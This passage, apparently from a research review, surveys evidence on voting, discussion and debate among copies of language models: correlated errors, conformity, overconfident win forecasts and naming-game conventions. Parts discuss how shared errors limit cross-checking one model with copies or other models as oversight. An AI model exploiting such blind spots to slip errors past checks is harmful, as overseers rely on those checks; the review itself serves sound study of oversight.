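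Some of the agreement depended on an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the majority chose the same content in every order tested on 56 percent of questions for GPT-4.1 and 35 percent for GPT-4.1 mini.

Sampling noise does not explain the confident errors. On 28 percent of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, everyone who ran the question found at least 80 percent agreement among the copies, with at most 30 percent of them correct, even though they had written their own prompts. A few of the answer keys may be wrong or ambiguous, which would make the models look less accurate than they are.

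### Errors that copies share

Voting cancels mistakes only when voters make them on different questions or choose different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two different models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, the wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

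Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Faulty answer keys could contribute to this trend, since two models that correctly answer a mislabelled question will appear to share an error. But Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared models' ratings of job applicants' résumés with people's ratings.

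Copies of one model should share even more errors than different models do. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues ran 200 copies on each of 128 problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. When the most common answer was wrong, it made up 65 to 87 percent of the wrong replies. Two wrong copies would then give the same answer at least 42 to 76 percent of the time, even though they could write any answer.

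Models evidently agree partly because they share habits of choosing, as well as mistakes about facts. In another test, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but some pairs of different models still matched more often than chance, with agreement scores of up to 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

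Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If each accepts a fraction p of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both accept a given false claim is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each copy has a probability p = 0.10 of accepting a false claim, the chance that two copies both accept it is 1 percent if their errors are independent and 10 percent if they are identical. If copies of a model always accept the same false claims, their errors have a correlation of 1, and a second copy would catch none of the first copy's errors.

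Using a different model as the second voter helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true/false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. The average error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If each model is wrong 10 percent of the time (p = 0.10), that difference would cut shared errors from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. In their data, shared errors fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with the other. When they used the models' written answers instead, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

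Larger mixed committees have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask models about both a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. In their illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The test detects those 6 errors. It misses the other 4, where the models reject the true claim, because answers that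 are wrong but consistent pass the test.

### Where voting does find the truth

Self-consistency became popular because it improves results on many reasoning tests. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) puts the typical gain at 5 to 20 percent on arithmetic, commonsense and science benchmarks. The theorem of Choi and colleagues implies that voting produces such gains when the right answer is already the most common one.

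Suppose a single copy is right 40 percent of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over twelve wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 5 percent, and a committee of 25 copies picks the right answer about 99 percent of the time. If its errors all go to one wrong answer, that answer gets 60 percent, and the committee is right 15 percent of the time. Members of the second committee also agree with each other more often than members of the first.

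Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that combining answers works in mathematics because a separate checker can filter out the wrong ones. Checkers do help, but self-consistency picks the most common answer without one. In their data, that answer was wrong on only 4 to 26 percent of MATH problems, depending on the model, so counting answers was usually enough. On the harder AIME problems, it was wrong on 4 to 76 percent. A vote works when the copies' errors are scattered and rarer than the right answer. This is more common in mathematics, but it doesn't depend on having a checker.

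The comparison between AIME and GPQA in Ding's data fits this. AIME questions have a thousand possible answers, so copies that make mistakes are unlikely to agree by accident. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA, where each question has only three wrong options. In a simulation, stopping once the copies had reached a consensus reduced the number of samples per question from 50 to about 20, with no increase in errors.

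Combining copies' answers can also help with numerical estimates, where no checker is available and exact agreement is rare. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) asked ten older models questions such as how many marbles fit in a measuring cup, and took the median of 30 answers. Llama-3.1-70B's median was off by 49 percent of the true value on average, compared with 107 percent for its most common answer and 655 percent for a single answer at temperature zero. Taking the median limits the effect of wild guesses, but it can't correct a tendency to guess too high or too low. It barely helped GPT-4, whose average error was 100 percent for the median and 104 percent for the single answer.

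## When copies argue, can the outcome be foretold?

The outcome of a discussion or debate, unlike that of a vote, depends partly on how the copies react to one another. Most of the evidence on discussion is indirect, showing how closely the result follows the opening answers, which any observer could count. In a more direct test, on adversarial debate, models forecast whether they would beat a copy of themselves.

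### Discussion compared with a vote

Choi and colleagues compared voting with discussion among five copies on seven benchmarks. The table gives percentage accuracy for the plain vote and for two rounds of discussion in which every copy read every other copy's answer.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, vote | Qwen2.5-7B, discussion | Llama-3.1-8B, vote | Llama-3.1-8B, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
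| School mathematics | 94.0 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Professional medicine | 79.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Formal logic | 54.0 | 55.6 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| Completing a passage | 80.3 | 80.3 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
| Commonsense questions | 83.0 | 85.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| Matching human preferences | 48.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Average | 76.9 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 69.3 |

A single copy averaged 72.1 percent for Qwen and 62.0 percent for Llama. Discussion and voting both did better than that, and voting did best. For Qwen, voting's lead over discussion comes entirely from the arithmetic benchmark. Over the other six benchmarks, discussion averaged 73.4 percent and voting 73.2. Llama provides stronger evidence for voting, which beat discussion on five of the seven benchmarks.

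Qwen's average accuracy fell from 73.8 percent after two rounds of discussion to 70.5 percent after five, and Llama's fell from 69.3 to 67.6. Choi and colleagues report that the average accuracy of the individual copies stayed roughly flat from round to round, as their martingale theorem predicts. Qwen's arithmetic looks like an exception, because one copy was right 81 percent of the time but the group was right only 67 percent after three rounds. The group's opening vote was almost always right, so if copies only counted one another's answers, the group should not have ended up less accurate than a single copy, and something else in the discussion must have misled them.

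Two rules that tied the discussion to the vote made the discussion more accurate. Under one, a copy kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. Under the other, each copy adopted the majority's answer with 30 percent probability and otherwise answered afresh. After five rounds, these rules raised Qwen's average accuracy from 70.8 percent to 75.2 and 75.8 percent, still below the vote's 76.9 percent. They should also make a discussion easier to forecast, since the opening majority is more likely to remain the majority. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the vote and the best discussion were within half a percentage point of each other in accuracy on both benchmarks tested.

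The harm from discussion varies between models. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran groups of three copies for two rounds on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, and repeated this five times. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 33.6 percent to 24.4 percent after discussion. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 3.4 to 4.4 points on every benchmark, while GPT-4o-mini's changed by less than a point on each. Of these changes, only Mistral's is large compared with the standard errors.

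Researchers have to follow individual groups to learn how well the opening vote predicts the end of a discussion. Accuracy alone can't show this, because if discussion overturned as many right majorities as wrong ones, the score would stay the same but the outcomes would still be hard to forecast.

### How far the opening answers settle the end

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested groups of three copies on 2,400 questions about knowledge, morals and safety. They used three small open models. Each copy first answered alone, then spent three rounds reading the other two copies' responses along with its own previous one. In a control condition called *reflection*, the copies had the same number of rounds but saw only their own previous responses.

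When groups began split two to one and ended unanimous on questions with a reference answer, they settled on the opening majority's answer 76 percent of the time for Qwen3.5-9B, 73 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 83 percent for Gemma-4-E4B. Neutral copying would give 67 percent. The 95 percent intervals have lower bounds of 69, 67 and 76 percent, so the majority seems to have had an advantage beyond neutral copying, though the evidence for Llama is weak.

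That advantage doesn't prove that the copies conformed, because the opening majority is also evidence of which answer the model usually gives. Suppose a model picks one of two answers 80 percent of the time, and three copies that have split two to one all answer again without reading anything. When the new answers are unanimous, they match the opening majority 79 percent of the time. Measuring how often unanimous reflection groups matched their opening majority would show how much of the effect arises this way. Batra and colleagues instead compare how often groups became unanimous at all, which happened between 2.1 and 2.7 times as often with discussion as with reflection.

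When the opening majority was wrong in their experiments, discussion ended in unanimous agreement on that same wrong answer 76 percent of the time for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54 percent for Qwen and 43 percent for Llama in the reflection control. Reading one another's responses therefore made the opening vote a better predictor of the final answer in these cases.

A forecaster who gives every two-to-one majority a 76 percent chance of prevailing has an expected Brier score of 0.18 if that rate is correct, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. This forecast requires running the opening round, but seeing those answers helps more than knowing the answer distribution perfectly. Suppose a model answers yes 70 percent of the time, unanimous groups of three stay unanimous, and split groups end on the opening majority's answer 76 percent of the time. A forecaster who knows only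 the 70 percent figure should always predict yes and will be right 72 percent of the time, while one who sees the three opening answers will be right 85 percent of the time. A model that predicts its own answer distribution more accurately can't close this gap, because the opening answers depend on random draws.

There is little left to forecast after the first round. Batra and colleagues extended the discussion to twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. All figures are percentages of groups.

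| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copy changed its answer after the first round, discussion | 90 | 70 | 88 |
| The same, reflection | 80 | 14 | 67 |
| Initially divided groups unanimous at round twelve, discussion | 98.9 | 93.8 | 97.5 |
| The same, reflection | 36.8 | 35.9 | 35.4 |

Many copies that change their answer do so before they write any reasoning. Batra and colleagues forced copies to answer immediately after reading the others' responses, then compared that answer with the one each copy eventually wrote. Among copies that changed their answer, the forced answer already matched the new one 65 percent of the time for Qwen, 52 percent for Llama and 49 percent for Gemma. With reflection, the figures were 22, 35 and 13 percent. Copies that kept their original answer almost always gave it when forced to answer immediately, too. Forced answers could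 therefore replace some of the discussion, as long as the opening responses are available.

The two theories of discussion described earlier differ on whether copies count answers or weigh arguments. Batra and colleagues tested this by deleting parts of the messages and measuring the change in a copy's odds of giving a peer's answer over its own previous one. On Qwen, messages containing only the peers' answers multiplied those odds by about 1.8, while those containing only their reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. A forecaster who sees only the count of answers is therefore missing the more influential part. However, reasoning usually reveals the answer it supports, so the test doesn't fully separate the two effects.

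The way a prompt attributes a response also matters. Labelling a peer's response as the copy's own, without changing its text, multiplied the odds in its favour by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Describing the peer as having a strong track record instead of a poor one also had a large effect, larger than that of calling it a professor instead of a member of the public. A forecaster who knows the opening answers but not the exact discussion prompt may therefore predict the wrong result.

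### Agreement without persuasion

Members of a group can also converge without persuading one another. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven different models judge whether computer programs were correct. The models ran at temperature zero, first alone and then for three rounds in which each was shown the others' verdicts and short extracts from their reasoning. The share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 percent after one round and to 99.3 percent after two more. The majority verdict changed on only 2 of the 291 programs, both times from wrong to right, so the initial vote predicted the final verdict on the other 289.

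Those programs were easier than average to judge. Shu dropped a program whenever any model's reply lacked a readable verdict, which removed 277 of the original 600 in the first round of discussion. Four-to-three splits made up 31 percent of the dropped programs but only 4 percent of those that remained. The near-perfect record is therefore weak evidence about close votes, where a forecaster would most want help.

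Shu repeated the first round under several conditions to find out why the models converged. On 280 programs, 43.2 percent of the verdicts were unanimous at the start. The next table shows the percentage afterwards.

| What each model saw before judging again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| No peers, only a request for a careful second look | 83.6 |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2 |
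| The peers' real verdicts without their reasoning | 89.6 |
| The peers' real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9 |

A second look alone produced about four fifths of the increase. The displayed verdicts mainly influenced the direction of the changes. Even when they were random, and so contained no information about the program, 89.5 percent of changes went towards the displayed majority. The peers' reasoning raised unanimity by about four points, a small effect compared with that in the experiments of Batra and colleagues, though Shu's models saw at most 400 characters of each argument.

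Copies of one model converged much less when they reconsidered alone. At least 71 percent of the programs on which Shu's models first disagreed became unanimous after the second look. In Batra and colleagues' reflection condition, only about 36 percent of the divided groups were unanimous after twelve rounds. Temperature may explain part of the difference. Batra and colleagues used temperature 1, at which copies keep drawing random answers, so a group can agree in one round and split again in the next. Shu's questions were also easier, which probably contributed to the difference.

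Shu measured how often each of seven models changed its verdict between the opening vote and the first round of discussion. The rates ranged from 0.7 percent for GLM-5-Turbo to 26.1 percent for Doubao-Seed-1.6, and the models ranked in almost the same order when their peers' verdicts were random. A model's readiness to change its answer may therefore be a stable trait, which researchers could measure in advance and use to forecast outcomes on new questions. With only seven models, however, the ranking may partly reflect differences in accuracy or style.

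Predicting that a group will agree is much easier than predicting that it will be right. Before discussion, 16 of the 24 wrong majorities in Shu's experiment came from split votes, so disagreement could have warned of two thirds of the errors. After three rounds, all 22 remaining errors were unanimous. Batra and colleagues found the same pattern in copies. Discussion raised accuracy over the opening vote by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma and by 0.5 points for Llama, though the Llama gain was statistically uncertain. Compared with reflection, discussion raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

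They express the loss of independence as a number of effective voters. If the correctness of three voters has a correlation of ρ, they are worth

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. This is three when their errors are unrelated and one when they are always right or wrong together. On questions that first divided the group, three copies were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection.

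Discussion sometimes breaks up agreement. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) ran one round of discussion among three copies of Qwen2.5-72B on two sets of medical questions. The share of questions on which no two copies gave the same answer rose from 0.4 to 15.2 percent on the first set and from 5.6 to 14.2 percent on the second. Accuracy barely changed, which is odd if the copies lost their majority on so many questions. They may have already been getting most of those questions wrong, or the scoring may have picked an answer even without a majority.

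The effect depended on the model and the prompt. With Llama-3.3-70B, only 2 percent of questions in the second set lacked a majority after discussion. For Qwen, the rate dropped to 0.4 percent when the prompt required each copy to support its claims with named medical facts and say whether it agreed with specific claims from the others. A forecaster who assumed that discussion always leads to a majority would have done well with this prompt but been wrong on one question in seven with the other.

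### Does uncertainty show when discussion will help?

An overseer could save computation by holding a discussion or debate only where it is likely to improve the answer. One copy's confidence might identify those cases, even if it can't predict the conclusion. Baba and Chudziak (2026) tested this with an adversarial debate in *From Argument Components to Graphs*. The task was to decide whether one statement in a student essay supports another, attacks it or does neither. Gemini 2.5 Flash first gave each label a probability. The system accepted the most likely label if its probability was above a threshold. Otherwise, two more runs of the same model argued for the two most likely labels, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the debate.

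They scored the results by *macro F1*, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each label equal weight, however rare it is. The score was 0.562 with no debates, 0.561 when the system debated all 2,407 pairs of statements, and 0.585 when it debated only the 14 percent in which Flash was least confident. Debate seems to have helped where Flash was unsure, but debating the confident cases as well cancelled the gain.

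This is weak evidence. Baba and Chudziak appear to have chosen the best threshold by comparing scores on the test questions themselves. Only 42 of the pairs were attacks, so a few answers could change the score noticeably. With an average that gives common labels more weight, the best of the reported thresholds sent 48 percent of pairs to debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 0.578 without any debate, so much of the gain may come from passing uncertain cases to a stronger model. Flash's probabilities were also coarse. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 sent another 828 pairs to debate, a third of the total, so an overseer could not have finely adjusted the number of debates.

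Disagreement between two agents is another possible trigger for discussion. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) tested 30 pairings of open models on five benchmarks. Among other things, it compared discussing every question with discussing only those on which the two first answers differed. It measured how accuracy rises as a system discards its least confident answers, which shows whether its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. When confidence was based on the probability of the generated text, selective discussion did better on four benchmarks and worse on MMLU. This trigger requires an answer from each agent, so it uses a small sample of the vote and involves no self-forecast.

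Their main subject is how to state one level of confidence for the whole group. If two agents agree, with confidences c₁ and c₂, and their evidence is independent, the combined confidence is

c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂))

Adding the log-odds of two agents that are each 80 percent confident gives a combined confidence of 94 percent. Elahi and colleagues found that this formula gave overconfident results, because agents that have read each other's reasoning partly repeat the same evidence. Their correction multiplies the combined log-odds by a discount between 0 and 1, fitted on separate questions. A discount of 0.5 would reduce the 94 percent to 80, the confidence of one agent alone. The method uses confidence from both before and after the discussion, so it estimates whether an existing answer is right rather than predicting what a discussion will conclude.

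Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, try to predict the value of discussion from the task instead of from a copy's confidence. In their experiments, one agent works on a data table, a second criticises the result, and the first revises it. Let g be the share of the first agent's outputs that are already right, c the chance that the critic judges an output correctly, and r the chance that the first agent repairs an error once the critic has caught it. Criticism should help when it rescues more outputs than it ruins:

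(1 − g) × c × r > g × (1 − c)

Suppose the critic is right 80 percent of the time. If 20 percent of the outputs start out right and every error the critic catches is repaired, criticism corrects 64 percent of all outputs and turns 4 percent from right to wrong. If 90 percent start out right and only a fifth of the caught errors are repaired, it corrects 1.6 percent and turns 18 percent from right to wrong.

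Criticism raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score for finding errors in tables from 0.19 to 0.47 out of 1. But when models had to write a plan for cleaning a table, criticism lowered all four models' average scores by 1.6 to 15.5 points, though the smallest drop could easily be chance.

Parmar and colleagues report that their rule predicted the right direction for all nine types of task. However, their comparison lists the critic's accuracy only as "high" or "low", which leaves room to fit the rule to the results. On one task, 98 percent of the outputs were already right, so even with perfect repairs the rule predicts a benefit only if the critic is right more than 98 percent of the time. A critic rated "high" might not be that accurate. The rule also predicts an average effect for a type of task, so an overseer can't use it to predict how a particular discussion will end.

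None of these experiments asked a copy to forecast the final answer of a discussion among its own copies. A direct test could give a fresh copy the question, either alone or with the opening answers, and ask what the group would conclude. When the copy sees the opening answers, its forecast would have to be more accurate than simply predicting that the opening majority will win. The test would also need a generic control and a forecast from another model, since both could predict a majority win just as easily.

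### Debaters' forecasts of winning

An adversarial debate has no opening majority from which to predict the outcome. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, asked the debaters to forecast the result. Ten models argued six policy motions, and each side gave an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the model stated its chance of winning as a bet from 0 to 100. The two sides wrote each round's speeches at the same time, so when a debater bet, it had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's.

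In one version, every model debated a copy of itself on each motion, and the prompt described the opponent as equally capable. In another, the prompt also gave the model's chance of winning as exactly 50 percent. In a third, both sides could see the bets. Each row in the table is an average over 120 debaters, counting both sides of every debate.

| Opponent | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
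|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| A copy | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| A copy, with the chance given as 50 percent | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| A copy, with bets visible to both sides | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |

Debaters' final forecasts against a copy were 25 points too high on average, and unbalanced motions can't explain the excess. One side of a motion may be easier to argue, which would justify a higher forecast from the debater on that side. A jury of AI models did pick the side opposing the motion in 71.7 percent of the debates between different models. But every debate has one winner, so the two sides' forecasts should average 50 percent however unbalanced the motion is. If the opposing side wins 70 percent of the time, for example, well-calibrated debaters would forecast 70 percent on that side and 30 percent on the other.

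The rise is also a sign of poor calibration. New arguments should raise some of a well-calibrated forecaster's forecasts and lower others, with the changes canceling out on average. Instead, the average went up by 11 points. Even debaters who had read that their chance was exactly 50 percent raised their forecasts by 7 points. Most of that increase came after the rebuttal, and the further rise after the closing speech could be chance.

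In 35 percent of the debates between copies, both sides were more than 75 percent confident of winning. Prasad and Nguyen call this logically impossible, but that is too strong for a single debate. Two forecasters with different information can both have good reason to be confident, and each debater had read a speech that the other had not. The average across debates is better evidence of overconfidence, because differences in information cannot push the average of calibrated forecasts above 50 percent.

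If every debater had given the average final forecast of 75.2 percent, the Brier score would have been 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50 percent. But the bias varied a lot between models. When debating a copy of themselves, models gave opening forecasts that averaged 77 percent for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 56 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 43 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

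The bets are harder to interpret because the stakes were imaginary. The prompt encouraged models to think of the bets as amounts of money, but a model lost nothing by betting too much. A model that has just argued for one side may also stay in that role when it states its chances. Changing the prompt affected the bets. When Prasad and Nguyen told models to consider why the opponent might win, the average forecast rose by only 3 points over the debate. When they described the opponent as highly skilled, although it was still a copy, the opening forecast stayed at about 64 percent but the later rise shrank to 6.7 points. Asking a fresh copy that had read the speeches but argued for neither side would better test whether the model can forecast the result.

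The experiments ran between February and May 2025, on models far behind those of late 2026, so the size of the bias may not be the same in newer models. People are overconfident in debates too. In a 2007 study by Jonathan Meer and Edward Van Wesep, college debaters estimated their chance of winning at 65 percent on average, about the same as the models' opening forecasts when debating a copy of themselves.

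This is the most direct test of whether a copy can forecast an argument with another copy, but it measures only the average level of the forecasts, because Prasad and Nguyen had no reliable verdicts to compare them with. Their jury judged only the debates between different models, and its six members were unanimous on just 38 percent of those. The winning copy may still have tended to make the higher bet. If so, an overseer could predict the winner by comparing the two bets, even though both were too high.

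## Do large groups of copies reach conclusions no single copy favours?

Large groups of copies sometimes reach conclusions that no single copy favours. The clearest evidence comes from a game with no right answer, in which copies earn points for choosing the same word as a partner. In some cases, a copy asked alone leans towards one word, but a large group nearly always settles on the other. A model that forecast the group's choice by reporting its own first choice would usually be wrong in these cases. None of the experiments below tested whether a copy can predict what a group of its own copies would choose, so any conclusions about self-forecasts are inferences.

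### The naming game

Researchers use the *naming game* to study how a population comes to share a word when nobody imposes one. At each step, two random players each choose a word without seeing the other's choice. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Both remember what happened, and each usually faces a different partner next time.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with groups of 24 copies of one model. Each copy gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt showed each copy its last five games but mentioned only "Player 1" and "Player 2", so it gave no sign of a larger group. The researchers shuffled the list of words for every copy in every game, so a habit of choosing the first option could not favour any particular word.

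The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three Llama models, with ten letters as the words. Groups of each model settled on one letter, within about 15 rounds for all but the oldest Llama. The letters were equally good, so each should have won equally often, but some won much more often than others.

The preferences of single copies explain part of this. When the whole alphabet was available, copies with no memory of earlier games overwhelmingly chose A, and the groups always settled on A. But when the list was ten letters without A, single copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 had no detectable preference, yet their groups still favoured particular letters.

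To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M and measured how a copy of Llama 3.1 chose after different histories.

| What the copy remembers | Chance that it picks M |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% |
| It played Q, its partner M | 95% |
| It played M, its partner Q | 0.5% |
| It played M then Q, its partners Q then M | 85% |
| It played Q then M, its partners M then Q | 55% |

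The last two histories are the same except that the letters are swapped, yet a copy picks M more than half the time after both. If it treated the letters alike, it would pick M 85 percent of the time after one and 15 percent after the other. Averaged over the most likely histories, the chance of picking M is 49 percent after one game and 56 percent after two. Each extra M also enters a partner's memory, so the preference for M grows until the whole group plays M.

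The group's preference therefore comes from the individual copies, but only those with certain memories show it. It doesn't appear when one copy is tested with an empty memory, but testing the same copy with a range of invented histories would reveal it.

### Why the size of the group matters

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used this idea to study groups far too large to run directly. With two words and a memory of five games, a copy can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded the model's probability of choosing each word for every memory, then simulated the game by drawing from those probabilities.

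The experiments used eleven word pairs, many about social groups, and four models. The pairs below gave the same kind of result with both Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o.

| Words | One copy with an empty memory | Groups of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| American, Mexican | Leans towards Mexican | Lean further towards Mexican |
| White, African | No clear preference | Favour African |
| straight, gay | Leans towards straight | Favour gay |

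Interaction can therefore amplify a single copy's preference, reverse it, or create one where there was none. Which option a group favours also depends on the model. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 favoured "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama favoured "his", although single copies of all four models behaved almost identically.

Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appears only in groups of six or more. In a very small group, the first chance match tends to decide the outcome, because the matched word soon fills every copy's memory. If each copy starts with a 60 percent chance of saying "straight" and a 40 percent chance of saying "gay", two copies in their first game both say "straight" 36 percent of the time and both say "gay" 16 percent of the time. That means 69 percent of first-game matches are on "straight", so a very small group tends to settle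 on the word its copies preferred at the start.

In a larger group, different pairs of copies match on different words, and copies from different pairs then meet. Most copies soon have mixed memories, and how they respond to those memories matters more than what they would say with none. Llama's responses to mixed memories move the group towards "gay".

As groups grow further, the outcome becomes certain. When GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", the share of simulated groups that settled on "African" rose with group size from 63 percent to 72, 98 and then 100 percent. The expected Brier score of a forecaster who knows these rates falls from 0.23 to zero, while that of a forecaster who knows only that a single copy has no preference stays at 0.25. The group size needed for certainty ranged from two copies, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ-32B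 choosing between "Black" and "White".

Flint and colleagues explain this with a mean-field calculation, which replaces the individual copies with averages over the group. Let x_k be the fraction of copies with memory k, and let P_k(i, j) be the chance that a copy with memory i has memory k after playing a partner with memory j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ x_i x_j P_k(i, j), summed over all i and j

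The first term counts copies that lose memory k when they play again, and the second counts copies that acquire it. The equation leaves out chance, which typically moves an even first-round split by 10 percentage points among 24 copies but by only half a point among 10,000. It is therefore a poor approximation for 24 copies and a good one for 10,000. Large groups all start with empty memories, so they follow nearly the same path to the same end.

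The equation also shows which agreements can last. Suppose nearly all copies of Llama output "straight" and a few deviate. The deviation eventually grows by about 29 percent in the time each copy takes to play once on average, so the agreement breaks down. Near full agreement on "gay", a deviation shrinks by about 6 percent in the same time. For GPT-4o, agreement on either word would last, but a group that starts with empty memories would settle on "gay". For Llama, when the options are "less" and "more", neither agreement is stable, and large groups never settle.

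By contrast, a bigger group is no easier to forecast under neutral copying, so the effect of size depends on how members respond to one another.

The simulations match real model runs fairly well. For Phi-4 with a memory of three games, Flint and colleagues compared the stored probabilities with 1,000 real answers for each of 64 memories. Four of the 64 differed significantly at the 5 percent level, when chance alone would produce about three. They also compared whole-group outcomes in three cases and found close agreement, but they used only 20 or 50 real groups for each size, so they could have missed differences of several percentage points.

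A bigger limitation is that the game rewards only agreement. The copies also had to answer before giving a reason. A committee reasoning about a factual question has evidence that favours one answer, and these results don't show how often interaction would lead it to a different one.

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* provides some evidence from more practical tasks. In one test, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano discussed which stocks to buy. In another, groups of six identical copies judged which of two AI-written replies was better. At temperatures below about 0.5, a modest initial lean towards American stocks, or towards the model's own writing, became the group's consensus within a round or two, and performance fell. Groups at higher temperatures resisted the lean better.

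The paper's theory starts from a standard equation for magnets. If m is the share of yes answers minus the share of no answers, the next round's value is

m′ = tanh(Jm/T + h/T)

Here J measures how strongly copies conform, h is their own lean toward yes, and T is the temperature. When h/T is 0.05, a copy that sees no majority says yes 52.5 percent of the time. With the same h/T, the group settles at 55 percent yes if J/T is 0.5 and at 94 percent if J/T is 1.5. In this model, a forecaster who knows the copies' lean but not their conformity could be off by nearly 40 points.

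Temperature matters much more in discussions than in the plain votes that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied, where raising it rarely changed the winner. Temperature affects how closely each round of a discussion follows the one before, so its effects can build up.

### Whether models already know how the game ends

A model that has read about the naming game might be able to predict the outcome without simulating anything. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the copies may recognise a coordination game and reproduce the ending that published research describes.

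Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules that Ashery and colleagues had used and asked each one, ten times, whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would "converge globally". They used GPT-4.1 to score the replies and checked the scores by hand. Most models recognised a coordination game and said that players should repeat a successful choice. A smaller number, though still many, predicted convergence.

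This experiment comes closest of all the naming game experiments to asking a model to forecast what the group will do. But the scoring checked only whether the model predicted that the game would converge to a single outcome, so a model could get full marks without being able to predict whether the group would choose Q or M. The question was also about the game in general, not about copies of the model, so it resembles a generic control.

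Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models had not predicted how a population would behave. Barrie and Törnberg's example answer describes two players who find a match and stick to it. When Ashery and colleagues asked several models whether they faced a single player or a population, the models always answered that they faced a single player. Predicting that two players who meet repeatedly will agree is much easier than predicting that 24 players with changing partners will.

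They add that the strategy the models described would not produce agreement in a population. If every pair kept its first successful word forever, pairs that had matched on Q would never agree with pairs that had matched on M. In the experiments, copies usually repeated a word after a success but switched after a failure, which allowed one word to spread.

The reply also points to results that a remembered ending would not explain. The winning word varies between models and between runs. Groups of Llama 3.1 that all started on their weaker word drifted to the stronger one without outside pressure. Copies that always played a different word could overturn a settled choice, and the share needed ranged from 2 percent (one copy in a group of 48) to 67 percent, depending on the model and the word.

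The last point is weaker than the others, because published research also describes how determined minorities change conventions, and the models may have been trained on it. But a model couldn't learn from that research that its own copies will prefer M to Q. Barrie and Törnberg's argument is therefore a more plausible explanation of why the groups agree than of what they agree on.

They also object that the simulation has a built-in rule that discards other words after a match, which would make agreement trivial. Ashery and colleagues reply that this rule is a standard part of the game and explains only how a pair agrees. Later simulations by Flint and colleagues weaken the objection further. Those simulations drop the oldest game from a copy's memory when a new one no longer fits, and most groups still reach agreement.

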